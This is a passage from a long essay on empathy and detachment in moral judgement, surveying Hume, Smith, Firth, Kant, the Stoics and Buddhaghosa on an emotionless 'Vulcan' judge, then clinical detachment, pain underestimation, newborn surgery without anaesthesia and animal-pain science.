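Bloom's book is subtitled *The Case for Rational Compassion*, and compassion as he describes it is a feeling. Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy* quotes him defining it as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others." In the same magazine's *Quoted*, he says that being a good person probably has more to do with such feelings, along with intelligence, self-control and a sense of justice, than with a high level of empathy. So he is asking people to regulate their emotions and be impartial, not to be unemotional, and certainly not to be indifferent.

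His case therefore depends on people being able to feel compassion without affective empathy, as a parent does when she comforts a child who is afraid of the dark. Some researchers have tried to train the two separately.

Compassion may not avoid the charges against empathy. According to the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson uses "empathic concern" for feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness. Participants who moved Sheri up the waiting list may therefore have felt the warm concern that Bloom recommends. If so, compassion can be as unfair as shared pain, and only the reasoning in Bloom's "rational compassion" protects the other children.

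Bloom can accept this and say that compassion is easier to combine with reasoning because it is less overwhelming. But he still needs compassion in his account, because something has to make a reasoner care about the children she is counting. A Vulcan could have the intelligence and apply the principles of justice, and it would need no self-control to resist pity because it would feel none. It would lack the distanced love, unless judging that a child matters, and acting on that judgement, is close enough to that love.

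## Whether an ideal moral judge would feel anything

Bloom's "distanced love" has a long history. Philosophers and religious teachers have often described someone who judges better than others because he has given up some of his feelings, though they have disagreed about which ones he must give up. A philosophical Vulcan has no feelings, so if emotion only distorted moral judgement, the Vulcan should come closer to these ideals than any human could.

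### Hume's steady point of view

David Hume thought that people approve of a character because contemplating it pleases them, and disapprove because it makes them uneasy. *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices* (1740) traces most of these feelings to sympathy, meaning something close to affective empathy. He argues that we can't perceive another person's feelings directly, so we infer them from their causes or effects, and the idea we form becomes so lively that it turns into the feeling itself. Hume writes that if he were present at a serious operation, the laying out of bandages and the heating of the irons would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon began. A Vulcan in the same room could infer that the patient was terrified but would not come to feel that terror.

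Hume raised an objection to his own theory. If sympathy fades with distance and esteem doesn't, esteem seems to come from something else. He answered that people correct for their own position. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody says it has become less beautiful. People make the same allowance for character by adopting "steady and general points of view" and sympathising with those who deal with the person they are judging. If each praised and blamed only from his own position, they could hardly hold a conversation.

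The correction often changes what people say more than what they feel. A man may love his diligent servant more than he loves Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books. But he doesn't call the servant more praiseworthy, because he knows he would admire Brutus more if he had known him equally well. The feeling also doesn't have to be strong enough to act on. Hume says he might dislike a badly designed house out of sympathy with its owner, yet refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it.

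If a judgement can rest on what someone would feel from a better position, it seems a Vulcan could work out what a human would feel there and give the same verdict. Hume would probably have objected. In his later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he claims that anyone unmoved by human happiness and misery would be equally indifferent to virtue and vice. He doubts that any such person exists, since nobody would tread on a stranger's gouty toes as willingly as on the pavement. But someone can be indifferent to vice and still recognise it, as the thrill-killer Robert Harris apparently did.

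Hume has a better argument in his earlier book. If people had no natural feelings of approval and blame, he says, words like "laudable" and "odious" would be as unintelligible to them as an unknown language. A Vulcan could learn these words from humans, much as a colour-blind man learns which jumpers other people call green, but it would be reporting human judgments rather than making its own.

### Smith's impartial spectator

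Adam Smith begins *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) with a man whose brother is on the rack. As long as the man himself is comfortable, he cannot perceive through his senses what his brother is suffering. He has to imagine himself on the rack, and when he does, he feels something weaker than his brother's agony but somewhat like it.

1. Nobody experiences another person's feelings directly, so a spectator can form an idea of them only by imagining what he would feel in that person's situation.
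2. Being in pain makes people miserable, and imagining that they are in pain makes them somewhat miserable too, in proportion to how vividly they imagine it.
3. So a spectator who vividly imagines someone else's suffering will feel some of it.

On this account, the spectator doesn't need to be especially kind to feel something, because the feeling comes with imagining well. A man who pictured the rack and felt nothing would not have pictured it properly. The first premise is too strong, because people can also work out what others feel from general knowledge. The patients who had never felt pain did this when they rated toothache. Smith could reply that such patients have only a limited idea of toothache, which is roughly what Cath means by bronze-standard knowledge.

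Smith's spectator responds more to a person's situation than to the feelings that person shows. A man who has lost his reason may laugh and sing, but onlookers still pity him because they imagine how they would feel in his condition if they could still understand it. They are wrong by the standard of empathic accuracy, since he is cheerful. Smith doesn't count this as an error, because he wants to know which feelings a situation calls for, and the man in it may be unable to tell.

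Grief seems to require a different exercise. When Smith condoles with a father who has lost his only son, he imagines what he would feel if he were that father, not what he would feel as Adam Smith if he had a son who died. He therefore changes "persons and characters" as well as circumstances. This is hard to reconcile with the previous example, because a spectator who took on the character of the man who had lost his reason would laugh along with him. The spectator has to become the other person enough to see how things look to him, while remaining himself enough to judge, and Smith gives no rule for how much of each. When an octopus has a torn arm, people can easily imagine a human with the same injury, but that may be the wrong thing to imagine.

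After imagining the situation, the spectator compares what he feels with what the other person feels. For Smith, approving of someone's anger means finding that one goes along with it. If I imagine the insult and feel mildly annoyed, I will think that a man who smashes a chair in response has gone too far. Spectators always feel less than the person concerned, because they can't forget that they are safe. The sufferer knows this and lowers his feelings to a pitch that others can share. Smith says their feelings can be in harmony ("concords"), though never identical ("unisons").

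People also use the imagined impartial spectator to judge themselves. Later in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith describes dividing himself into two people, one who acts and one who examines the action from outside. People learn to do this by living among others who react to them. In his view, someone who grew up entirely alone could no more think about the beauty of his own mind than the beauty of his own face.

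Smith allows for approval without feeling. A stranger passes us in the street in deep distress, and someone tells us that his father has just died. We may be busy and feel almost nothing, yet we don't think his grief is excessive, because we know from experience that we would share it if we took the time to picture his situation. Smith calls this "conditional sympathy". It fits the exhausted nurse who understands a father's tears without being moved by them, but not the Vulcan, which would not share the grief however long it pictured the situation. In his final chapters on other moral systems, Smith insists that the sympathetic feelings of the impartial and well-informed spectator are the only precise measure of whether a feeling is appropriate, so on his view a spectator without feelings could not provide that measure.

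However, spectators' feelings can be a poor measure. Smith reports that people despise beggars and rarely feel serious compassion for them, though they readily pity a rich man who loses his fortune. He can reply that a well-informed spectator would do better. But someone can know exactly how little a beggar eats and still not grasp what living on so little is like, so the spectator also seems to need a better imagination.

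### Firth's ideal observer

The American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. He defined this observer by six conditions.

- It is omniscient about non-moral facts. If it also had to know the moral facts, the definition would be circular.
- It is "omnipercipient", which means that it can imagine all those facts at once, including the consequences of every possible act, as vividly as if it were perceiving them.
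- It is disinterested, so it doesn't want anything for a particular person just because of who that person is. A judge who wants her own son to win the race fails this condition.
- It is dispassionate.
- It is consistent, and always reacts to the same act in the same way.
- It is otherwise a normal human being.

Firth's ideal observer is omnipercipient as well as omniscient, which means it pictures everything it knows. A minister may know that an air raid killed 600 people, and be able to recite their names and ages, without picturing one of them under the rubble. The observer pictures all 600, along with everyone the raid might have saved.

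Firth calls an observer "dispassionate" if it lacks emotions directed at particular individuals as such, and he gives jealousy, self-love and personal hatred as examples. A dispassionate observer can still feel horror at a child's being burned, as long as it would be equally horrified whoever the child was. If "dispassionate" meant "without emotion", as the word suggests, the conditions would conflict. Assuming Smith is right about imagination, an observer who imagined 600 deaths as vividly as if it were there would be horrified, so an observer without emotion could not have imagined them that vividly.

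This removes the contradiction but leaves two difficulties. The first is that a mother's grief is for her own child in particular, which makes it the kind of emotion the observer can't have. But to be omnipercipient, the observer has to imagine her grief as vividly as if it were present. Firth would need to distinguish imagining a partial emotion from having one, and to explain why imagining it so vividly doesn't lead the observer to have it. The second difficulty is the amount of suffering the observer has to imagine. A normal human who vividly imagined every injury in a single city would probably collapse. The observer must therefore be abnormally resilient, and it isn't obvious that someone that resilient would still react as a normal person does.

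Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that observers who met all of Firth's conditions might still react differently. He had seen a relevant case during his fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona, which he later described in *Ethical Theory* (1959). Hopi children tied captured birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and the adults he spoke to saw little wrong with this. Brandt looked for a difference of belief that would explain their attitude, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but found none.

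A defender of Firth's theory could answer that people can share the belief that birds feel pain without all vividly imagining that pain. Perhaps the adults had never done so, and perhaps the people who were shocked had never vividly imagined what the game meant to the children. If ideal observers still disagreed, then not every ideal observer would condemn the game, and by Firth's definition it would not be wrong for either Brandt or the Hopi. A critic might reasonably find it strange that a single hard-hearted but otherwise qualified observer could be enough to stop a bird's suffering from counting.

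Other critics complain that nobody can find out how such an observer would react. Linda Zagzebski points out that people can at least try to be impartial, but can hardly imagine being omniscient and omnipercipient. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord makes a similar complaint, comparing the ideal observer with Hume's general point of view, which ordinary people can take up. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, criticises a later version of the theory by Jonathan Harrison that also requires a dispassionate judge. She argues that the judge has to be passionate, partly because passion motivates action. Motivation seems less important for an observer who only has to react than for someone who has to act, for example by freeing a trapped wombat.

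A Vulcan easily meets two of the conditions for an ideal moral judge, disinterest and dispassion. It fails a third, omnipercipience, because it can't vividly imagine how a burn feels. It may also be unable to have the reaction that is supposed to define an act as wrong. That reaction can't simply be the belief that the act is wrong, because the definition would then be circular, so it has to be something like a feeling or a felt demand.

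### Kant's cold benefactor

Kant is the philosopher most often accused of wanting a judge without feelings. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to the sufferings of others, but who helps them because it is his duty. Kant finds more worth in this man's character than in that of someone who helps because he enjoys spreading happiness.

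The passage is about which motive deserves moral credit. Kant doesn't say that the cold man understands other people's suffering better, and his account of the coldness suggests that the man understands it worse. Kant says the man may be cold because he bears his own troubles with unusual patience and supposes that others can do the same. If so, he makes the simulator's error of attributing his own reactions to everyone else. He would know that he ought to help a neighbour in pain but might give her too little help.

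In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant distinguishes the will to share in other people's feelings from mere susceptibility to them, which spreads through a crowd like warmth or a contagious disease. He argues that nobody has a duty to catch another's pain, because if my friend is suffering and I can do nothing for him, letting his pain infect me makes two people suffer instead of one. But everyone has a duty to take an active part in what happens to others, and therefore an indirect duty to cultivate natural compassion as a means to it. Kant concludes that people should not avoid sickrooms, debtors' prisons or the places where the poor live in order to spare themselves painful feelings.

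Kant explains that nature gave us feelings such as compassion to do what the thought of duty alone might not. On that reading, compassion is a backup motive. Some later Kantians, such as Nancy Sherman, argue that emotions also help people notice when a duty applies. Kant's advice to visit sickrooms supports both readings, since a visitor may come out more willing to help and better informed about what the patients lack.

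Kant extends a similar thought to animals. He thinks that people who treat animals cruelly dull their own sympathy with suffering, and so damage a disposition that is useful in dealing with other humans. But he thinks they owe the duty to avoid such cruelty to themselves, not to the animal. His dutiful person could therefore be perfectly regulated and still give the octopus no weight of its own.

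Whether Kant would accept a Vulcan as an ideal moral judge depends on which of his remarks one starts from. In the lectures that Chalmers quotes, he says that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know objects but not be moved by them. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that a human with no moral feeling, meaning no capacity to be pleased or displeased by whether an act accords with duty, would be morally dead. Yet he also thinks a perfectly rational being, such as God, would need no feeling of respect to follow the moral law, because nothing would tempt it to do otherwise. A Vulcan isn't tempted by pleasure either, and it could test a principle without emotion by asking whether everyone could act on it. So Kant could perhaps trust a Vulcan's verdicts about duty but doubt that it would ever act on them.

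### What the Stoic sage still feels

The Stoics, a school of philosophers founded in Athens around 300 BC, held that a wise person has no passions. They defined a passion as an excessive impulse that rests on the false judgement that something other than one's own virtue is truly good or bad. They sorted passions into fear, appetite, pleasure and distress. A man terrified of losing his house believes that losing it would be a real evil, and the Stoics thought he was wrong.

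The Stoics thought the sage would still have some feelings. Diogenes Laertius, who wrote a history of Greek philosophy in about the third century AD, reports that they recognised three "good feelings", which replace three of the passions.

| Passion | Good feeling that replaces it |
|---|---|
| Pleasure | Joy |
| Fear | Caution |
| Appetite | Wishing, which includes goodwill and affection towards others |
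| Distress | None |

The sage also has involuntary first reactions. Aulus Gellius, a Roman author, tells of a Stoic who turned pale during a storm at sea. When Gellius asked him about it afterward, the Stoic explained that even a wise man's face changes at a sudden danger, but he does not go on to believe that anything terrible is happening.

The gap in the last row of the table matters most for understanding others. The Stoics classed pity as a kind of distress, so the sage doesn't pity anyone. Seneca says in *On Mercy* that the sage will still do everything that people who feel pity do. He will give a shipwrecked man his hand and an exile a place to stay, and he will help people who are weeping without weeping himself. This is close to what Bloom recommends. Kant also admired this in the Stoic who wanted a friend so that he would have someone to rescue, but noticed that if the rescue failed,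 the same Stoic would ask why it should matter to him.

Smith objected that the Stoics tried to eradicate private affections that they should only have moderated, and that they did not allow a man to feel even an impartial spectator's reduced sympathy for his own family and country. He recommended something near Stoic apathy towards one's own pain or poverty. But he thought that a man who felt no more for the death of his own son than for the death of any other man's son was neither a good father nor a good son, and that novelists such as Samuel Richardson taught this better than the Stoics.

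Smith is unfair in one respect, because the sage has affection and goodwill and so is not indifferent to his son. But Smith is right about grief, for which the sage has no substitute. The sage's beliefs are a deeper problem. He prefers that people not drown, and acts accordingly, but strictly speaking he doesn't think drowning is bad for them. If Lee is right that anyone who knows how agony feels can tell that it is bad, the sage's calm rests on a mistake. The Stoics also held that humans owe no justice to other animals, because they are too unlike us, so the sage's goodwill might not extend to the animals in the rock pool.

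The Stoics at least saw the danger of confusing calm with callousness. According to Diogenes Laertius, they said a bad man can also be called passionless, in the sense that he is hard and unfeeling.

### Equanimity and its near enemy

Buddhist writers warned meditators about that danger. Early Buddhist texts teach four attitudes together: loving-kindness, compassion, joy at others' good fortune, and equanimity. Buddhaghosa, who wrote the meditation manual *The Path of Purification* in Sri Lanka in the fifth century, names a "far enemy" for each, which is its opposite, and a "near enemy", which a meditator can easily mistake for it.

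| Attitude | Near enemy | Far enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Loving-kindness | Greedy attachment | Ill will |
| Compassion | Grief rooted in worldly attachments | Cruelty |
| Joy at others' good fortune | Delight in one's own worldly gains | Resentment or boredom |
| Equanimity | Indifference that comes from ignorance | Greed and aversion |

The second row resembles psychologists' distinction between compassion and personal distress. The last row is about detachment. An equanimous person sees beings as equals and is neither drawn to some nor repelled by others. An ignorant person may be just as calm because he hasn't noticed that anything is at stake. The driver who leaves the injured fox on the road could seem equanimous when he is actually ignorant.

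Equanimity and indifference may look exactly alike in someone sitting calmly beside a sickbed, but Buddhaghosa's account suggests a test for telling them apart. He says a meditator should develop the other three attitudes before equanimity, and he compares the four to a mother's attitudes to her four sons. She wants the small child to grow up, the sick one to recover, and the one in his prime to enjoy his youth for a long time. She doesn't worry about the son who is managing his own affairs. If that son fell ill, she would presumably start worrying, whereas an indifferent mother would not.

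Impartiality enters earlier, in the training for loving-kindness. Buddhaghosa asks the meditator to imagine sitting with a friend, a stranger and an enemy when bandits arrive and demand one of the four to kill. The meditator is impartial only when he would hand over none of them, not even the enemy or himself. This goes further than Firth's disinterested observer, who might calculate that one of the four had the least to lose.

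Equanimity also has a weakness. Buddhaghosa says that it arises from seeing that beings own their deeds, meaning that what happens to them follows from what they have done, in this life or an earlier one. This thought can help a meditator stop fretting over what he can't change, but a lazy meditator could use it to decide that the beggar brought his hunger on himself, a version of the rich man's calm argument about self-reliance.

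In the deepest meditation on equanimity, as Buddhaghosa describes it, the meditator's feeling is neither pleasant nor painful. While it lasts, he may be closer to a Vulcan than anyone else in these traditions, but he reaches this state through compassion and later leaves it. Even fully trained disciples still feel physical pain. An early discourse compares a trained disciple in pain to a man hit by one arrow, and an ordinary person in pain to a man hit by two, the second being his misery about the first.

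### Whether a Vulcan could sit as judge

None of these ideals is a model of absence.

| Ideal | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hume's judge | The effect of her own position on her verdicts | Sympathy with the people a character affects |
| Smith's spectator | Self-preference and excess | Fellow-feeling, weaker than the sufferer's |
| Firth's observer | Emotions about particular individuals as such | Vivid imagination and general emotions |
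| Kant's dutiful person | Dependence on feeling as a motive | Moral feeling and cultivated sympathy |
| Stoic sage | Passions, including pity | Joy, caution and goodwill |
| Equanimous meditator | Attachment and aversion | Loving-kindness and compassion |

Hume and Smith would reject the Vulcan as an ideal moral judge because they think moral judgements are made from the judge's feelings. Firth would reject it because it can't imagine suffering. The Stoics and Buddhaghosa would find it calm enough, but lacking the goodwill and compassion that separate a wise person from a callous one. They might accept it if Chalmers is right that a Vulcan could value others without feeling anything, especially the Stoics, who cared more about correct judgement than about warmth. Kant comes closest to accepting it, but only for questions that principles can settle.

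The Vulcan might still judge well. Except for Hume and Smith, these writers were describing how humans should improve, and humans start with feelings, so they naturally asked which to keep. Hume's and Smith's arguments would apply to any judge, because they are about what moral judgement consists of. Someone who thinks that moral truths don't depend on anyone's reactions, as Lee does about the badness of pain, can reject those arguments and still think that a judge who has never been in pain is missing evidence.

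A Vulcan might be more useful assisting the judge than as the judge. Smith's spectator, absorbed in the octopus, can forget the twenty trout in the next pool, and Hume's judge can start favouring her servant again. A Vulcan could point out both lapses, since it would only need to list who is affected and remember what the judge said last time, but it would have to ask the judge how much a trout's suffering matters.

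## Trained detachment in medicine and animal science

Medical schools have tried to train people to be something like the ideal judge that philosophers imagined. For much of the twentieth century, the schools taught doctors to keep their feelings from interfering with their work, while many scientists learned to leave feelings out of their descriptions of animals. Both professions made serious mistakes about pain in those years, though it is harder to say whether detachment caused them.

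### Osler's steady doctor

The Canadian William Osler was the most celebrated physician in the English-speaking world when he died in 1919. *Foreword to Sir William Osler* (Lamb, 2018) calls the advice in Osler's essay "Aequanimitas" perhaps his most famous. He first gave the essay as an address to students at the University of Pennsylvania in 1889, and new residents at Johns Hopkins still receive a copy, according to *Aequanimitas and apathy* (Eschenroeder).

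Osler ranked no quality in a doctor above "imperturbability", which he defined as "coolness and presence of mind under all circumstances". He regarded it as largely physical, and wanted students to train their nerves until no professional trial could make them blush or turn pale, because a doctor who looks flustered quickly loses his patients' confidence. He thought that its perfect form depended on having seen so much disease that nothing came as a surprise.

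A doctor could follow that advice and still feel a great deal. But Osler also called "a certain measure of insensibility" a necessity for calm judgement and delicate operations, and in everyday practice he preferred doctors to be callous and think only of the good they could do. He asked students to become obtuse enough to act firmly without hardening their hearts, but didn't explain how.

The rest of the address is about equanimity, the mental counterpart of a steady face, and here Osler was mostly worried about irritation. He advised a doctor who finds a quack remedy in his best patient's bedroom not to be annoyed, because the more closely he studies his patients' weaknesses, the more they resemble his own. A doctor could become less annoyed with people in this way without pitying them any less.

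Osler argues that coolness keeps a doctor's hands steady and judgement clear, and that it helps the patient feel confident in the doctor. He says little about whether it helps the doctor understand how the patient feels, though later supporters of detachment claimed that it does.

### Detached concern

In 1963, the psychiatrist Harold Lief and the sociologist Renée Fox described how medical students acquire "detached concern". They suggested that the detachment that lets students dissect a corpse without disgust also seems to let them listen to patients with empathy but without getting emotionally involved. Doctors had reason to want this detachment, since feelings might bias a diagnosis, treatment often hurts, and a doctor who shared every patient's misery might burn out. Their concern was supposed to come from a commitment to healing, much as Kant's cold benefactor acts from duty.

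The comparison with dissection is not reassuring, because a corpse has nothing to tell the student. A patient does, and may decide not to.

*Your pain is not mine*, a critique of clinical empathy, accepts that empathy has slowly replaced detached concern as medicine's core value over the past 20 years. But the change was partly in vocabulary. Halpern (2003), in *What is Clinical Empathy?*, complained that leading medical educators defined empathy as a form of detached cognition, so a doctor could be "empathetic" in their sense without feeling anything.

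### What patients tell an attuned doctor

The psychiatrist and philosopher Jodi Halpern made the best-known case against the older ideal of detachment in her 2001 book, *From Detached Concern to Empathy*. She argued that detachment causes doctors to miss information. Halpern (2017) restates the argument using later research.

1. Before patients talk about something emotional, they usually hint at it, often with a gesture.
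2. A doctor who resonates with the patient's feeling responds to the hint, often without words, and the patient then says more. A doctor who asks good questions but seems unmoved tends not to get this response.
3. The shared feeling also guides what the doctor imagines, and so what she thinks to ask about next.
4. So an attuned doctor finds out things that a detached doctor misses.

Halpern illustrates the argument with an oncologist whose young patient seems anxious after breast cancer surgery. The oncologist feels a little of this worry herself, and her raised eyebrows show it. The patient then tells her that she is afraid of what the illness will do to her marriage. She also wants further treatment, although surgery alone gives her a better than 95% chance of avoiding a recurrence. She already understands the figures, which a detached doctor might explain again. The oncologist instead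 imagines the situation with the patient's fear in mind and realises that the patient feels cursed and believes that someone unlucky enough to get cancer so young is bound to be in the other 5%. After they talk about this, the patient cries and eventually reconsiders.

For the third step, Halpern asks us to imagine a friend who says her husband gave her a vacuum cleaner for Valentine's Day. The scene we picture will depend on whether we sense that she is delighted or hurt.

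The second step rests on researchers' observations of real consultations, which are better evidence than doctors' opinions of their own empathy. But patients respond to what they can see. A patient might confide just as much in a doctor who felt nothing but raised her eyebrows at the right moment, while a doctor who felt a great deal but kept the inscrutable face Osler recommended might learn nothing. So the evidence counts more clearly against looking detached than against being detached.

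Halpern doubts that acting would work for long, and one of her own cases illustrates why. The patient was a powerful businessman whom a rare disorder had suddenly paralysed from the neck down. Her gentle, sorrowful approach shamed him, and he lost interest in talking. When she came back, she adopted a brisk, businesslike manner and asked what he disliked about talking to her. He yelled at her, she listened, and he began to trust her. The brisk manner was an act, but she had not planned what followed. A very good actor, or a detached doctor with enough experience of angry patients, might still have managed.

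The most disturbing of her cases seems at first to support detachment. Ms G, an artist in her fifties with diabetes, learned after her second leg amputation that her husband was leaving her for someone else. She refused the dialysis that kept her alive. Within a day her doctors had agreed, and they increased her morphine until she fell into a deep sleep and died. They were not cold, and two of them said they would want to die if they were her. But a week earlier their notes had predicted a reasonable quality of life. She had felt just as hopeless after her first amputation and recovered, and friends were keeping a daily vigil outside her door.

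Ms G's doctors shared her despair and mistook it for a judgement about her prospects. Halpern, who helped treat her, thinks they should have asked what else she felt and noticed how anxious they had become. If she is right, the ideal of detachment did harm indirectly, because doctors who think they have put their feelings aside have no reason to check how those feelings affect their decisions. That is plausible, though a doctor who really had felt nothing might have reread the notes. The case supports Halpern's view that feelings are useful as clues, and it also shows the harm they can do when nobody checks them.

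### Doctors watching needles

In two small studies, researchers measured how doctors' brains respond to other people's pain. In 2007, Yawei Cheng and colleagues scanned 14 doctors who practised acupuncture and 14 people without that experience while they watched needles or cotton swabs touch mouths, hands and feet. In the comparison group, the needles activated the anterior insula and other regions that respond when people are in pain themselves. The doctors showed no such response, but had more activity in regions associated with regulating emotion and thinking about other minds. The British Psychological Society quotes the researchers' view that doctors need this kind of control for "successful professional practice".

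Decety, Yang and Cheng (2010), in *Physicians down-regulate their pain empathy response*, used scalp electrodes, which show the timing of a response much better than a scanner does. They showed 120 similar pictures to 15 specialists in internal medicine and 15 people of similar age and education. The comparison group's brains responded differently to needles than to swabs within about an eighth of a second, and again after about a third of a second. The doctors' brains showed no detectable difference at either time.

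The doctors in both studies also thought the needles hurt much less. The 2007 figures come from HealthDay's *Brain 'Switch' Helps Doctors Deal With Patients' Pain*.

| Average rating out of 10 | Doctors | Comparison group |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2007, pain | about 3 | about 7 |
| 2010, pain | 3.28 | 6.56 |
| 2010, unpleasantness | 3.02 | 6.33 |

The doctors could still tell which pictures showed something painful. Neither study shows that their ratings were too low, because neither compared them with what the people in the pictures felt. Most people who have had a blood test would probably rate the prick of a small needle nearer 3 than 7, so by the standard of empathic accuracy, the comparison group may have been further off than the doctors.

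The studies are also weaker evidence of regulation than the second one's title suggests. An eighth of a second leaves little time to control a feeling deliberately. The doctors had seen thousands of needles, so they may have felt no alarm to control. Decety and colleagues accept that familiarity may have contributed.

In the 2010 study, the doctors scored almost exactly the same as the comparison group on questionnaires about concern for others and catching other people's emotions, so they didn't seem to be unfeeling in general. This makes it less likely that medicine simply attracts people who feel little, although the groups were small and self-reports aren't always accurate. A weaker reaction to needles is also weak evidence of how doctors react to a patient's grief.

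Doctors may respond differently to a patient they are trying to help. Harvard Gazette's *Doctors can feel their patients' pain* (2013) describes an experiment in which doctors felt painful heat on their forearms, then relief that seemed to come from an electronic device. The device was a sham, and the researchers had secretly turned down the heat. When the doctors then used the device on a patient they had met, brain scans showed activity in regions associated with expecting pain relief. Doctors may therefore have seemed "switched off" in the needle studies partly because the task gave them nobody to treat.

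### Whether detachment causes underestimation

Hospitals and clinics provide better evidence that professionals underestimate pain. In *Professionals underestimate patients' pain*, Seers and colleagues (2018) reviewed 80 studies, covering 20,496 patients, that compared a professional's rating with the patient's own within 24 hours. They counted only differences of at least 10% of the scale, or one point out of ten. Of the 11 best studies, 10 found that professionals underestimated pain. The gap tended to widen as the pain got worse.

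Part of that widening could be a statistical effect. If a patient rates her pain at the maximum of 10, a nurse's rating can only match hers or be too low. A nurse who guessed at random would underrate most patients in severe pain, but she would also overrate most patients in mild pain, so random error doesn't explain why professionals' ratings are too low overall.

Detachment might explain this, because a doctor who has stopped reacting to pain has lost one sign of how bad it is. In the 2010 study, people in the comparison group whose brains distinguished more sharply between needles and swabs also gave higher pain ratings, with a correlation of 0.83. Among the doctors the correlation was only 0.13, so they seem to have based their ratings on something else. Decety and colleagues warn that staying calm may lead doctors to underestimate patients' pain.

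But there are several other explanations, and they could all be partly true.

- Professionals have seen worse. A nurse who spent the morning with burns victims may give a broken wrist a 4 that the patient, who has never broken anything before, gives an 8. An experiment that Kenneth Prkachin and two colleagues published in 2004 supports this, because people who had just watched faces in strong pain became less willing to say that others were in pain.
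- Professionals may suspect that some patients exaggerate, especially when they ask for strong drugs.
- The hot–cold empathy gap would affect even a tender-hearted nurse, as long as she was comfortable herself.
- The causation may run the other way. A doctor who believes that a procedure hardly hurts has less to feel upset about.

Prkachin, Solomon and Ross, in *Underestimation of Pain by Health-Care Providers*, found that providers underestimated patients' pain across 40 years of research, and considered how this bias varies with the kind of pain and the provider's experience. Experience is a poor measure of detachment because it changes both what doctors feel and what they compare each patient with. To separate these effects, researchers would have to follow students through their training, measure how strongly they react to suffering, and check their estimates of pain against patients'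 own ratings. Until someone does this, we can say that detachment and underestimation often occur together in medicine, and that one could plausibly contribute to the other.

Doctors can correct the mistake without feeling more, by asking patients to rate their pain and believing the answer. This doesn't work for patients who can't speak.

### Operating on newborns

Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia. In 1985, Jeffrey Lawson, born very prematurely, had heart surgery in Washington with a drug that paralysed him but did not relieve pain. He died some weeks later. His mother, Jill, found out afterwards what had happened and made it public.

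Doctors gave reasons for the practice. Many thought that a newborn's nerves were too immature to produce pain, that crying and flinching were reflexes, and that the baby wouldn't remember anyway. They also feared that anaesthetics would kill babies who were already very weak. That fear showed concern for the babies, so it would be unfair to blame the whole practice on indifference. But the paralysing drugs kept babies from crying or moving, which hid signs that might have made surgeons doubt the other reasons.

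As a young doctor in Oxford, Kanwaljeet Anand noticed that babies came back from surgery in a terrible state. In 1987, he and two colleagues published a randomised trial with 16 premature babies who needed a heart operation. All received the usual paralysing drug and nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Half also received fentanyl, a strong painkiller. The babies without fentanyl had much larger surges in stress hormones and blood sugar, and more complications afterwards.

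The trial measured hormones, which could in principle have changed without the babies suffering. But it undermined the strongest argument for leaving the drug out. If fentanyl made babies safer, doctors could justify using it without first settling whether babies felt pain. Later in 1987, the American Academy of Pediatrics said that doctors should not withhold anaesthesia from babies merely because of their age.

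Many parents, guided by sympathy, would have correctly said from the start that a baby who screams when cut is in pain. The experts' caution led them to the wrong answer. But an anaesthetist could not determine from sympathy alone what dose of fentanyl a very small baby would survive.

### Rollin on the pain that science ignored

The philosopher Bernard Rollin gave a similar account of animal science in *The Unheeded Cry* (1989). In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin and his follower George Romanes wrote freely about what animals felt. Early in the twentieth century, behaviourist psychologists such as John B. Watson insisted that science should deal only with behaviour. Rollin argued that scientists had changed their philosophy without any discovery showing that Darwin was wrong, and had then taught the new philosophy to students as though it were a finding.

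1. Science should accept only what someone can observe or test.
2. Nobody can observe an animal's pain.
3. So scientists have no grounds for saying that an animal is in pain.
4. So they have no reason to give it a painkiller.

The second premise is true only of direct observation, and nobody directly observes another person's pain either. The last step is worse, because a lack of proof that a being feels pain doesn't justify ignoring the possibility.

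Rollin also pointed out that scientists did not apply the doctrine consistently. They tested painkillers for humans on rats, which makes sense only if rats' pain is something like ours. He recalled finding almost no research on pain relief for laboratory animals when he searched for it in 1982. By his account, a 1973 American textbook of veterinary anaesthesia did not mention relieving felt pain as a reason to use anaesthetics, which vets used to keep animals still. Research on animal painkillers grew quickly after 1985, when Congress passed laws Rollin had helped draft that required laboratories to control animals' pain.

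The rule required an unusual kind of detachment, in which a scientist left feelings out of her explanations but could still have them herself. Rollin noticed that many scientists followed the rule at work and worried about a limping dog at home. But anyone who spends years describing a rat's squeals as "vocalisations" may find it easier not to be moved by them.

### Measurement as the remedy

Defenders of detachment can point out that the behaviourists were reacting to real mistakes. Romanes had relied heavily on anecdotes about clever pets, and in the 1900s many people, including some experts, believed that a German horse, Clever Hans, could do arithmetic. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was watching for tiny movements his questioners made when he had tapped the right number. Owners who see guilt in a scolded dog make a similar mistake, and fondness for the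 animal doesn't prevent it.

Scientists then corrected their own errors through measurement. Anand changed medical practice with evidence from blood samples. In 2000, a British team ran an experiment that a researcher without emotions could have designed. They offered lame and healthy chickens two feeds, one of which contained a painkiller. The lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than the healthy birds did, and the lamer they were, the larger the share they chose. A limp could be purely mechanical, but it is harder to explain why a bird with no pain would choose its food this way.

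The defender is right about method but leaves out why the experiments came so late. Researchers could have offered painkillers to lame chickens decades earlier, even under the rule that science should study only behaviour, since choosing a feed is behaviour. Few people thought it worth asking whether the birds were in pain when they had been trained to believe that the question had no scientific answer. A bereaved mother, a doctor troubled by grey-faced babies and a philosopher who lobbied Congress helped put pain on the agenda. At least some of them were upset, and it would be odd to regard that as a defect in their understanding. The best results seem to have come from people who cared whether a creature was in pain and then tested for it as dispassionately as they could.

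### Compassion with less distress

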